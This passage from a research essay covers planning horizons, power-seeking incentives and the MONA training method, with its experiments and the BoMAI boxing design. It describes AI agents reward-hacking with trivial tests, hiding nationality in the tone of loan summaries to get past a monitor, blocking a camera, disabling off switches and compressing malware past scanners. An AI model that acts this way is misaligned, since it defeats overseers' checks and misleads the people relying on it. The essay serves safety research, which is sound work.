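After one step of work, the agent's best course is to gather for five steps and then earn 2 for each of the last 14, which adds up to 28. After one step of gathering, it needs only four more and then earns 2 for each of the last 15, which adds up to 30. So even with its search depth set to 1, the shallowest possible, the planner starts the detour and behaves exactly as if it had searched all 20 steps.

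An engineer who needs leaf values can keep them if they count reward only up to the planner's total horizon. In this example the break-even horizon is 10 steps, so a total horizon of 9 is short enough. The leaf value must then cover only the 8 steps after the first. Working scores 1 + 8 = 9 and gathering scores 0 + 8 = 8, so the agent works. With a rolling window, the leaf value always covers the window length minus the search depth, so one value function is enough. With a fixed end date, the value function needs the time as an input because the number of steps left keeps changing.

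The leaf value usually comes from a neural network, and its horizon depends on what the network was trained to predict. If the training targets were the results of whole games, or returns with γ at 0.997 as in MuZero's Atari training, the network's estimates include that long horizon. Each estimate is a single number that doesn't indicate its horizon, so anyone who uses an existing value network in a new planner should find out how the training targets were calculated.

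A reward, like a leaf value, can reflect outcomes beyond the planning horizon. A company's share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn over many years. An agent that maximises tomorrow's share price has a nominal horizon of one day, but it has a reason to do anything that raises those expectations. The same holds for any reward based on the agent's bank balance, market share or number of users, because these are valuable mainly for what they make possible later.

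Leaf values are hard to give up because they improve performance so much. *VPFlow* (2026), which plans over short stretches with a learned value function, reports that this works well where the values point the right way. On complex tasks with several stages, nearby values can be flat or misleading, and the short look-ahead becomes a handicap. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. When it scored its plans with a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was from each imagined state, success rose to 98% at both distances. This estimate works much like a leaf value, and it extended the planner's reach without any change to the search depth, so a limit on depth would treat the two versions alike.

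### How a rolling window permits endless growth

The second failure can occur even when the planner uses no leaf values. Suppose that at each step an agent can either harvest, which earns an amount equal to its current capacity, or invest, which earns nothing but multiplies its capacity by 1.5. It starts with a capacity of 1 and plans over a rolling window of four steps.

| Plan | Earnings over four steps |
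|---|---|
| Harvest four times | 4 |
| Invest once, then harvest three times | 4.5 |
| Invest twice, then harvest twice | 4.5 |
| Invest three times, then harvest once | 3.375 |

No plan that begins with a harvest earns more than 4, so the agent invests. Its capacity at the next step is 1.5, which makes every number in the table 1.5 times as large. The ranking stays the same, so the agent invests again. It always plans to harvest soon but never does. After 20 steps it has earned nothing, and its capacity is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 times what it was at the start, even though it never planned more than four steps ahead.

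Investing here is a detour of one step with *g* = 1.5, so the break-even formula gives a horizon of three steps. At three steps, investing and harvesting tie, and below that the agent harvests every time. Moving the horizon from just under the threshold to just over it therefore changes the outcome from no growth to endless growth. If each investment adds only 10%, the threshold is 11 steps.

Operators would soon notice an agent that delivers nothing, but the danger is harder to see if the agent gives up only part of its earnings when it invests. Suppose a step of investing still earns half of the present capacity. The agent again invests at every step, and its capacity grows just as fast, but from the third step on it earns more per step than an agent that only harvests. Its operators see output rise by half each step and probably regard this as a success.

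Discounting does not prevent the growth either. If the agent invests for *j* steps and then harvests forever, its discounted total is (1.5γ)ʲ/(1 − γ). When γ is above 2/3, this total rises with every extra step of investing, so the agent always has a reason to wait longer. Lattimore and Hutter's discounting agent eventually collected its reward, but they assume that rewards stay between 0 and 1. Once earning power can multiply, only something outside the planner, such as a shortage of computers to rent, stops the growth.

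A fixed end date does stop it. The agent invests until three steps are left and then harvests. How much it grows before that depends on the date:

| End date | Steps spent investing | Highest capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 steps | 7 | 17 |
| 20 steps | 17 | 985 |

The end date therefore has to be close as well as fixed. It must also be final. If the operators restart the agent every four steps with a new end date and let it keep what it has built up, its capacity is at least 7.6 times the original after five runs. This is far less than 3,300, but the capacity still grows without limit.

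In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) observed a harmless version of this failure in simulated robots and named it "horizon-reset procrastination". Their controller plans five short blocks of actions, carries out the first, then plans again. The original training objective scored only how close the robot would be to its goal at the end of the fifth block. Each new plan reset that deadline, so the robot could keep approaching the goal without getting there. Even when the goal was only one block away, the controller's plans came closest to it at block five.

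The remedy was to change the objective. The training data recorded how many blocks passed before each goal occurred, so the new objective scores the distance to the goal at that block and penalises any drift away from it in later blocks. In a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object into place, the new controller replanned after every block and succeeded in 94.5% of trials on average. A standard search planner succeeded in 34% of trials when it replanned after every block and in 90% when it carried out all five blocks first, as one would expect if it was also putting off its arrival. Each setting had only 50 trials, but the 34% result is too far below the others to be chance.

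Carrying out whole plans before planning again also helps with growth, because it turns the rolling window into a series of fixed end dates, but it makes the agent slower to react to surprises. Rewarding early completion, as Bansal and colleagues do, avoids this drawback. However, it suits tasks with a clear finish, and the open-ended task of earning money doesn't have one.

### How model error limits useful depth

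So far the world model has been perfect. Real ones make errors, which build up as the planner looks further ahead because each prediction starts from the previous one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rough rule that the error after H steps grows like εLᴴ/(L − 1), where ε is the error of a single prediction and L is how much the environment magnifies small differences at each step. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.2, the error is about 0.12 after 5 steps and 1.9 after 20. When L is below 1, differences shrink and long predictions stay usable.

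The planner makes matters worse because it picks the plan with the best predicted result, and the model has often overestimated that result. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner may give a high value to plans that would never succeed in reality. In machine learning, a model **overfits** when it learns accidental patterns in its training data that don't hold elsewhere. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) uses the term **planner overfitting** for behaviour that exploits errors in the world model.

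The main theoretical result comes from Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They separate two discount factors. The true one, written Γ here, is part of the task and determines how people judge the agent's performance. The planner may use a lower one, γ. The agent has seen *n* samples of what happens after each action in each state, builds a world model from them and plans as if that model were correct. The planning loss is how much worse it then does than a perfect planner, from whichever state makes the difference largest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

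loss ≤ R(Γ − γ)/((1 − Γ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n)).

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor γ if the transition probabilities were different.

The term before the plus sign is the **loss from short-sightedness**. It equals R × (1/(1 − Γ) − 1/(1 − γ)), which is the largest reward times the amount by which the true effective horizon exceeds the planner's. With a true horizon of 100 steps and a planner's horizon of 10, it is 90R. It falls to zero as γ approaches Γ.

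The part after the plus sign is the **loss from model error**. It shrinks as the agent collects more data and grows with the square of the planner's horizon. It also grows with Π, for the same reason that a flexible curve fits noise more easily than a straight line. At γ = 0, the agent takes the highest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts. When γ is close to 1, nearly every policy is optimal under some possible model, so the planner can fit its behaviour to noise in the data.

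*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) restates the bound with two changes to the loss from model error. It multiplies this loss by γ, which makes it zero for an agent that ignores the future and so never uses its predictions. It also multiplies the loss by a factor of at most 1 that depends on how much the possible models differ. The paper describes the two losses in the bound as bias and variance, which are statisticians' terms for error from an oversimplified method and error from limited data.

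The bound can be plotted as a curve for a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, a largest reward of 1 and a true discount factor of 0.99, using 100,000 samples for each state and action and δ = 0.05. For Π, Arumugam and colleagues counted the optimal policies in random problems of this size and fitted the formula 11eᵞ − 10, which gives about 20 at γ = 0.99.

| Planner's γ | Effective horizon | Cost of short-sightedness | Cost of model error | Bound on the loss |
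|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 1.4 | 91.4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 | 5.5 | 85.5 |
| 0.972 | 36 | 64 | 18 | 82 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 34.7 | 84.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 139 | 139 |

The bound is lowest at a γ of about 0.972, so the agent is better off planning about 36 steps ahead, even though people judge it over about 100. The best horizon grows roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so doubling the horizon takes about four times as much data. With a million samples, the best horizon reaches the full 100 steps.

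These figures illustrate the shape of the trade-off and shouldn't be used as settings. The largest possible loss in this problem is 100, so an upper bound of 82 rules out very little. Arumugam and colleagues find that measured losses follow the U shape much more reliably than the bound does.

Jiang and colleagues measured how a planner's loss varied with its discount factor, γ, in 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 records of experience, each ten steps long, and tried values of γ from 0 to 0.99. In a typical problem, the loss first fell and then rose as γ increased. The best γ increased with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, although the true value was 0.99. They found the same pattern for search depth in RockSample, a standard test problem, where the simulator was exact but the planner could run only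 a limited number of simulations. An intermediate depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation. The engineer splits the data into parts, plans with a model built from some parts, and scores the resulting policy in a model built from the rest. In their tests, this did about as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data. They warn that a small validation set can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

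Lowering the discount factor is not the only way to reduce planner overfitting. Arumugam and colleagues got an almost identical curve by keeping the discount factor fixed and having the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021) explain in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that, if rewards depend only on the state, lowering the discount factor leads to the same policy as keeping the true one and assuming a fixed chance, at every step, of landing in a completely random state. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 is equivalent to a chance of 1 in 11. Lowering the discount factor therefore treats every prediction as equally uncertain, including those for which the agent has plenty of data. In one of their test problems, with a small reward nearby and a large one far away, no method of this kind helped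 once most of the data came from an agent that already acted well.

### Recent evidence on short horizons

In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) add a second reason to plan less far ahead: agents rarely see the whole state of the world. They took 10,000 random problems with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The less the agent could see, the lower the discount factor at which its best policy stopped changing. With a single observation for all ten states, looking ahead made no difference. They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. The longest horizon gave the best results with exact sensors, but a shorter one could do better with slightly noisy sensors, and no horizon worked with very noisy ones. These agents learned a policy without planning, so the test concerns the optimisation horizon and not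 the search depth.

Current planners with learned world models mostly look only a few steps ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) looks six steps ahead, and a planner used as a baseline looks five. Both replan from a real observation after every action, which keeps errors from building up. In tests of HaM-World at other depths up to 20, looking further ahead did not always increase reward, and it multiplied the computing time.

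But long plans don't always fail because of their depth. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the return that planners predicted with the return they received. The planners overestimated by 2.05 to 2.19 at a depth of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps, so tripling the depth increased the overestimate by less than a fifth. Most of the overestimate came from the leaf values, which the training method deliberately sets high.

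Accuracy over one step also doesn't show how far ahead a model is useful. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a world model on a simulated navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. The versions also differed in how much history they took in, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* suggests that the method of scoring plans may be the cause, because with a better method the most accurate model became the best at reaching distant goals. But on a less accurate model, whose imagined states drifted away from anything real, planning with that method reached only 34% of goals, against 70% with a simpler score.

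An engineer can also let the depth vary. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) trains an agent to estimate how much model error builds up around each state and to plan further ahead where the model is reliable. This made learning more efficient than planning to the same depth everywhere, but the agent has no single horizon for an overseer to check.

### Why the most accurate horizon may not be safe

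With very little data, the horizon that gives the best performance may also be short enough to remove the reasons to gain power. The best discount factors in Jiang and colleagues' experiments correspond to effective horizons of two or three steps, well below the 7.7 steps at which the five-step detour becomes worth more than direct work. But in the worked curve the best horizon is 36 steps, and there the detour is worth about 1.7 times as much as direct work.

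The two numbers aren't tied to each other, and they tend to move in opposite directions as an agent improves, because better predictions make longer plans worthwhile while greater ability lowers the break-even horizon. Khetarpal and colleagues show that an agent that has learned from many related tasks can plan further ahead on the next one, even without more data about that task. They propose rules that raise the discount factor gradually as the agent gains experience. Under such a rule, an agent could pass a safety test with a short horizon and cross the break-even point months later without anyone changing a setting.

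Tuning by performance is also biased towards horizons long enough to make the agent gather resources, if gathering them raises reward at the true discount factor. Both the planning loss and the cross-validation score measure that reward, so the tuning procedure will select such a horizon.

The two decisions should therefore be separate. The engineer first estimates the shortest time in which the agent could gain useful power, and sets a ceiling below the resulting break-even horizon. This ceiling applies to the search depth and the leaf values together. The engineer can then tune for accuracy, using any horizon up to the ceiling. In the worked curve, a ceiling of 7.7 steps raises the bound on the performance loss from 82 to about 93 out of a possible 100. The engineer needs to repeat the estimate whenever the agent gets a better model or new tools.

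## Training on short horizons with far-sighted approval

An agent built on a language model has no depth setting, so anyone who wants to shorten its horizon has to do so in training. Reinforcement learning normally gives an action credit for all the reward that follows it. If a developer instead gives an action credit only for its immediate reward, training no longer teaches the agent to prepare for anything. This removes the agent's incentive to gather resources for later, but also its incentive to read the documentation before it writes code.

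*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to keep the useful preparation, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer looks at each action and predicts how much it will help with the rest of the task. The training procedure adds this prediction, called **approval**, to the immediate reward and ignores everything that happens afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if every step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

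MONA targets **multi-step reward hacks**. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would not want. A hack is multi-step if the high reward requires at least two of its steps. For example, a coding agent might write very easy tests and then write poor code that passes them. Developers usually change the reward once they notice such behaviour. MONA aims to prevent even the multi-step hacks that no overseer would recognise.

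### Approval in place of a leaf value

Approval does the job that a leaf value does in an explicit planner, because both stand for everything that comes after the steps counted directly. The difference is whose plans they reflect. In the earlier 20-step example, the leaf value was the most that the agent could earn later by any means, so the planner gathered resources. Suppose that an overseer supplies the number instead, by predicting what they would earn if they took over after the first step and just worked:

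| First step | Reward now | Leaf value | Total | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 28 | 29 | 19 | 20 |
| Start gathering | 0 | 30 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

An agent trained with approval works instead of gathering resources, because one step of gathering is no use to an overseer who doesn't intend to continue. If the overseer would have gathered resources too, the overseer would approve of gathering, but would then also understand and want the plan.

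The blog post *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, calls these two routes foresight via optimisation and foresight via reward. In the comments, Shah says he is fairly sure he got the idea from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly.

Developers already use part of this approach when they train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies. David Lindner told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that this is basically MONA. Whether to use MONA matters more for agents that take many steps. Some developers reward each step of an agent's work separately, which they call process supervision, but their training methods usually still add up the rewards over the whole run. An early step then gets credit for later rewards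 it makes possible, including rewards from a hack.

### The procedure

An engineer first decides what counts as one step. A step often has a natural size, such as one reply in a conversation or one request to a web server, but it can be larger. Lindner suggests that an agent could work for an hour and then have the overseer judge its approach, instead of working for a day and being graded on the result. He would choose the largest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or start something that people can't undo. The overseer must also be able to judge a whole step accurately. MONA gives no protection within a step, so the choice of step size, like the ceiling on a planner's horizon, depends on how quickly the agent could gain power. A very capable agent may need short steps, which give the overseer many more steps to judge.

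Next comes the horizon. Let r(k) be the ordinary reward at step k and A(k) the approval for the action taken there.

| Method | What training maximises for the action at step k |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(k) + γr(k+1) + γ²r(k+2) + … to the end of the run |
| MONA | r(k) + A(k) |
| M-step version | r(k) + γr(k+1) + … + γᴹ⁻¹r(k+M−1) + A(k+M−1) |

The M-step version is MONA when M = 1 and close to ordinary training when M covers the whole run. It suits tasks in which the overseer is too unreliable to supply all the foresight. Its window moves forward with each step, so investments that bring a benefit within M steps can still accumulate, as they did for the explicit planner.

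Rewards beyond the M-step cutoff still influence the agent's actions indirectly. With M = 3, the action at step 1 gets credit for rewards only up to step 3. But the agent's action at step 3 is trained on rewards up to step 5, and this changes which action is best at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues expect the effect to be milder than that of optimising distant rewards directly, but say it is hard to predict.

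The engineer then needs a source of approval, which can be human ratings, a hand-written formula, a model trained to imitate human ratings, or a language model with instructions. The overseer can take as long as they like to judge an action, and the agent may explain it first, although this gives the agent another opportunity to mislead them. The overseer must not use the action's actual outcome. For an agent that operates a computer, Shah would make an exception for the immediate result of each click. Otherwise an overseer might approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, although they could correct this at the next step by approving a click on the back button.

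The training needs little new code. With a neural network, the engineer collects complete runs as usual, cuts each one into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and applies the standard update. For small problems, the engineer can use value iteration, an exact method that works backwards from the end of the horizon one step at a time, and stop it after M rounds.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

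Farquhar and colleagues state what MONA removes as a theorem about **causal influence diagrams**, which show actions, states and rewards as points, with arrows from causes to effects. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier shown that an agent has an incentive to control something if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that the agent maximises.

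In ordinary training, an action affects the next state and through it all later states, and the rewards from all of these states count. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the reward and approval for the present action count, and later states do not affect them. By the theorem, the agent has an incentive to control the state its action directly produces and the reward and approval for that action, but no later state or reward.

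MONA gives a stronger result than a longer rolling window for an agent that could disable its off switch, because it also covers emergency stops at short notice. Disabling the switch takes at least one step, and under MONA only that step counts, so the agent gains nothing by resisting unless the overseer approves of it. The engineer has to choose steps small enough that the agent can't both disable the switch and benefit from doing so within one step.

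Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, for instance by making a bad action look good to a human rater. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, but a network can learn to plan far ahead even when training rewards only the next step. MONA can also reinforce the first step of a hack by accident, if the overseer happens to like that step best. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a training process that actively searches for hacks.

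### Writing tests for one's own code

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google language model from 2024, on two-step tasks. Both training methods used the same rewards, and the first-step reward served as approval. The methods differed only in whether the second-step reward also counted towards the first action.

In the coding task, the agent reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests for it. A second copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention how much of the problem the tests cover. The agent then writes the program and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length. This imitates work such as research, where people may have to rely on an agent to help define success. The researchers used a separate set of good tests only for measurement.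 Gemini already coded well, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

The two agents started to diverge after 300 to 400 training steps. When asked for a program that capitalises the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences, single letters and blank spaces. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was hacking openly. On a problem about sorting a list, the MONA agent sorted the list, but the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

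Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training produced higher training reward, but MONA did better on the separate tests.

Filan asks why the MONA agent doesn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner answers that the model scoring the tests probably scores thorough ones slightly higher, although its instructions mention only correctness. He thinks this fairly imitates a human who can't judge tests well but finds ten identical ones odd. The team did not try a reward for correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to make tests easy, but it did not itself create an incentive to write good ones. In this experiment, that incentive may have come from the scoring model's bias towards thorough tests.

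### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

The loan experiment tests whether an agent learns to hide its reasoning from a monitor. The agent reads an invented loan application and summarises it, then accepts or rejects the application based on the summary alone. The monitor, again a language model, penalises any direct or indirect reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary.

The researchers built the data so that cheating would increase an agent's reward. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses, reversed 30% of the labels at random, and then assigned nationalities to match the final labels. Cash flow gives the right answer 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

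In five runs with each method, MONA reached about 0.4 and ordinary training went well above that. Neither agent set off the monitor, whose average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. To find out how the ordinary agent did so well, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

The ordinary agent had encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when she was English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Neither version gave the monitor grounds to object, but the second step could infer her nationality from the tone.

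Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether this took two coordinated steps, by having an untrained copy of Gemini make the decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in training, the untrained copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was writing summaries that would sway any reader. Later, the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests it had learned both to write and to read a code.

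They later discovered that they had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty in one run, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still kept nationality out of the text and encoded it in the tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, so it first explored hidden ways of using it. Hidden reasoning can therefore appear even when open reasoning isn't penalised, and developers can't rule it out just by leaving the monitor out of the reward.

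MONA may have succeeded here partly because the training was weak. The first step doesn't reward the agent for encoding nationality in the summary, but the second step still rewards it for picking up any trace of nationality there. When Filan raised this, Lindner guessed that the model was not good enough at decoding such traces and that stronger training might change the result. The applications were also short enough for the agent to repeat nearly everything relevant. With long documents and a limit on summary length, Lindner would expect MONA to do worse unless the overseer also rewarded useful summaries.

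### Blocking a camera

The third experiment uses a much simpler world, which made it possible to vary the horizon. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The run ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in.

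The researchers calculated approval by training a well-behaved policy that pushes in a single box and working out its expected reward from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't help that policy, so blocking earns no extra approval. With this perfect approval and a one-step horizon, the agent did what the designers wanted. As they lengthened the horizon towards the full 50 steps, the agent blocked the camera for more and more starting positions, and eventually for all of them.

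The researchers then added random errors to the approval. A one-step agent often failed the task, but a longer horizon could make up for the poor advice. Lindner recalls that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps gave good behaviour even with noisy approval. More noise raised the lower end of this range, because the agent had to plan more for itself, but hardly changed the horizon at which hacking began. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

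In another version, the boxes were partly transparent and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When the hack required more boxes, the agent found it only at longer horizons, as the break-even formula would predict for a longer detour. Designers of a real agent won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they can't use results like these to choose a safe horizon.

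Random errors are also a mild test of MONA, as Lindner acknowledges, because they rarely favour the first move of a hack repeatedly. A human overseer who always makes the same mistake could favour that move every time. Nobody has yet worked out which kinds of consistent error MONA can tolerate.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network in place of value iteration and found the same contrast. They also started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera, and the network unlearned the hack in about the time it takes to learn the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA works by changing what training rewards, because only keeping the agent from discovering the hack would not have removed one it already knew.

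However, a longer horizon doesn't always make an agent more capable. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts only the first step takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the first path again. Because of examples like this, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that shortening the horizon always reduces hacking, although they expect that it usually does.

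### Where the approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues used the loan task to test approval based on trying an action out instead of predicting its results. After each summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The frozen copy never learned, so the agent couldn't develop a shared code with it. But the agent soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which swayed the frozen copy's decisions. In the causal diagram, this kind of approval adds an arrow from a later outcome back to the reward for the present action, so the theorem no longer applies.

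How much the approval depends on outcomes therefore matters a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, in roughly descending order of safety:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the action helps | The agent can't use plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge an action, but has to see why it would help |
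| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward from a hack and not mention the hack |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward they get | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack without realising it |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator, and judges the result | Only hacks that depend on something missing from the simulator disappear |
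| Lets the agent finish the task in reality, and uses the final reward | This is the same as ordinary training |

They expect that the right choice will often be to predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, because people can usually judge a plan more easily than produce one. The main experiments used this kind of approval.

Prediction markets show how easily an engineer can go wrong. The blog post by Farquhar and colleagues lists them as an acceptable source of approval, and they do only make predictions. But traders in a market on loan decisions might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

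Filan thinks approval fails when the overseer foresees an action's high reward but not the trick behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the action, and one who foresees both will reject it. Filan mentions an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda. Lindner agrees that such a policy could score best even under MONA, but doubts that training would find it, because each small move towards it would also have to look good to the overseer.

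Lindner thinks people rarely predict an outcome well without understanding how it will come about. Filan's best counterexample is an agent that sets up another optimiser, such as a company or a computer program. The overseer can see that the company will try to make a profit and can reasonably expect it to succeed, without knowing how. Lindner accepts that the overseer's approval would then depend on the outcome again, and says the team has no general way to prevent this. An overseer who approves the creation of new agents because of their stated goals could therefore lose most of MONA's protection.

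### A reproduction with learned approval

Human overseers can't judge every step of a large training run, so a trained model would have to supply much of the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a first attempt at this in the camera gridworld. Heath reran the value-iteration experiment, but took the neural-network results for ordinary training and for MONA with perfect approval from the original team's released data. Those figures confirm what the team reported, but he did not repeat the training independently.

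For the new part, Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimates the chance that an action leads to the intended result, and the other estimates the chance that it leads to the hack. The approval is the difference between the two estimates.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and hacks | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
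| Does what the designers want | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The 11.9% is hard to interpret because this agent had less than 1/600 of the full training. Heath's other runs also had between 768 and 3,072 steps, and he ran most settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last column isn't evidence that learned approval is safe. With full training, the agent might learn the task or exploit errors in the classifiers.

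Another problem is that the second classifier learned to recognise hacks from examples that somebody could label. Labelling is easy in a gridworld with one known hack, but MONA's main purpose is to prevent hacks that people would not recognise. A model trained only to imitate an overseer's predictions would be a closer test of whether it does.

### The costs and the remaining gaps

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the coding task, agents sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test input and printed the expected answer, which the researchers had to discourage with the penalty for length. A chatbot can also hack its reward in a single step by telling people what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect because the agent has fewer options within one step and can't first move into situations that no human has seen before.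 This argument is plausible for small steps, but it gets weaker as steps grow or agents become more capable.

How much ability the agent loses depends on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward that some expert policy would collect, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can choose the best available action at every step and the expert's choice is always available. They also prove that if approval equals the future reward of an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. But if the reward is flawed, the optimal policy may be a hack, and MONA would learn it. Approval therefore only protects against hacking when it reflects the plans of someone who wouldn't hack.

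The agent loses good strategies that overseers don't understand. The paper's example is the 37th move in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts at the time and later turned out to be brilliant. Overseers would probably not have rewarded it in advance. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example overstates the loss, since commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to explain a program's odd choices. He suggests training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it surpasses its teacher. Lindner likes the idea and is optimistic in general, because he can often recognise a good research proposal that he would not have thought of.

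In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still catch most hacks by monitoring and correct them. They made an exception for agents for which even rare, well-disguised failures would be unacceptable. Suppose an agent trained to make money starts sending out malware and a scanner catches it. If the developer then trains the agent against the scanner in the ordinary way, the agent may learn to compress the malware so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. Under MONA, compressing the malware would earn no extra approval, so the agent would have no reason to learn to do it.

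The case for waiting has weakened since the team announced MONA, when Shah wrote that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on the same multi-step tasks using software tools. R1-Zero, which had reinforcement learning after its initial training, exploited flaws in the tasks much more often than V3. The models openly justified many of their exploits in their written reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning, as the team recommended, could still catch those. The benchmark did not test MONA.

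The evidence for MONA itself still comes from small tasks that researchers designed to contain a hack. In a fourth task, which the team left out of its main results, pairs of agents bid against each other in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but they tried colluding and then stopped, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for a realistic demonstration but had not achieved one, largely because training language models over many steps was so difficult when the project began. He expected such training to be much easier by mid-2025. The original team had moved on to other work by then, and Heath's follow-up stayed in the gridworld.

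## Closing an episode off from the outside world

MONA needs short steps, which are hard to achieve when the agent can act on the outside world. Suppose an agent with an internet connection counts only its rewards over the next hour. It could spend ten minutes hiring someone to threaten the person who sets its reward, then benefit for the remaining fifty minutes.

Another approach makes outside power useless to the agent for the whole episode, however long it lasts. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical design for this, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or **BoMAI**. The agent counts only the current episode's rewards and runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Opening the door ends the episode. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving,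 and by then it has received every reward it counts. In the break-even formula, any detour through the outside world takes longer than the horizon, so it never increases the reward the agent counts, however much power it would bring.

### The room and the algorithm

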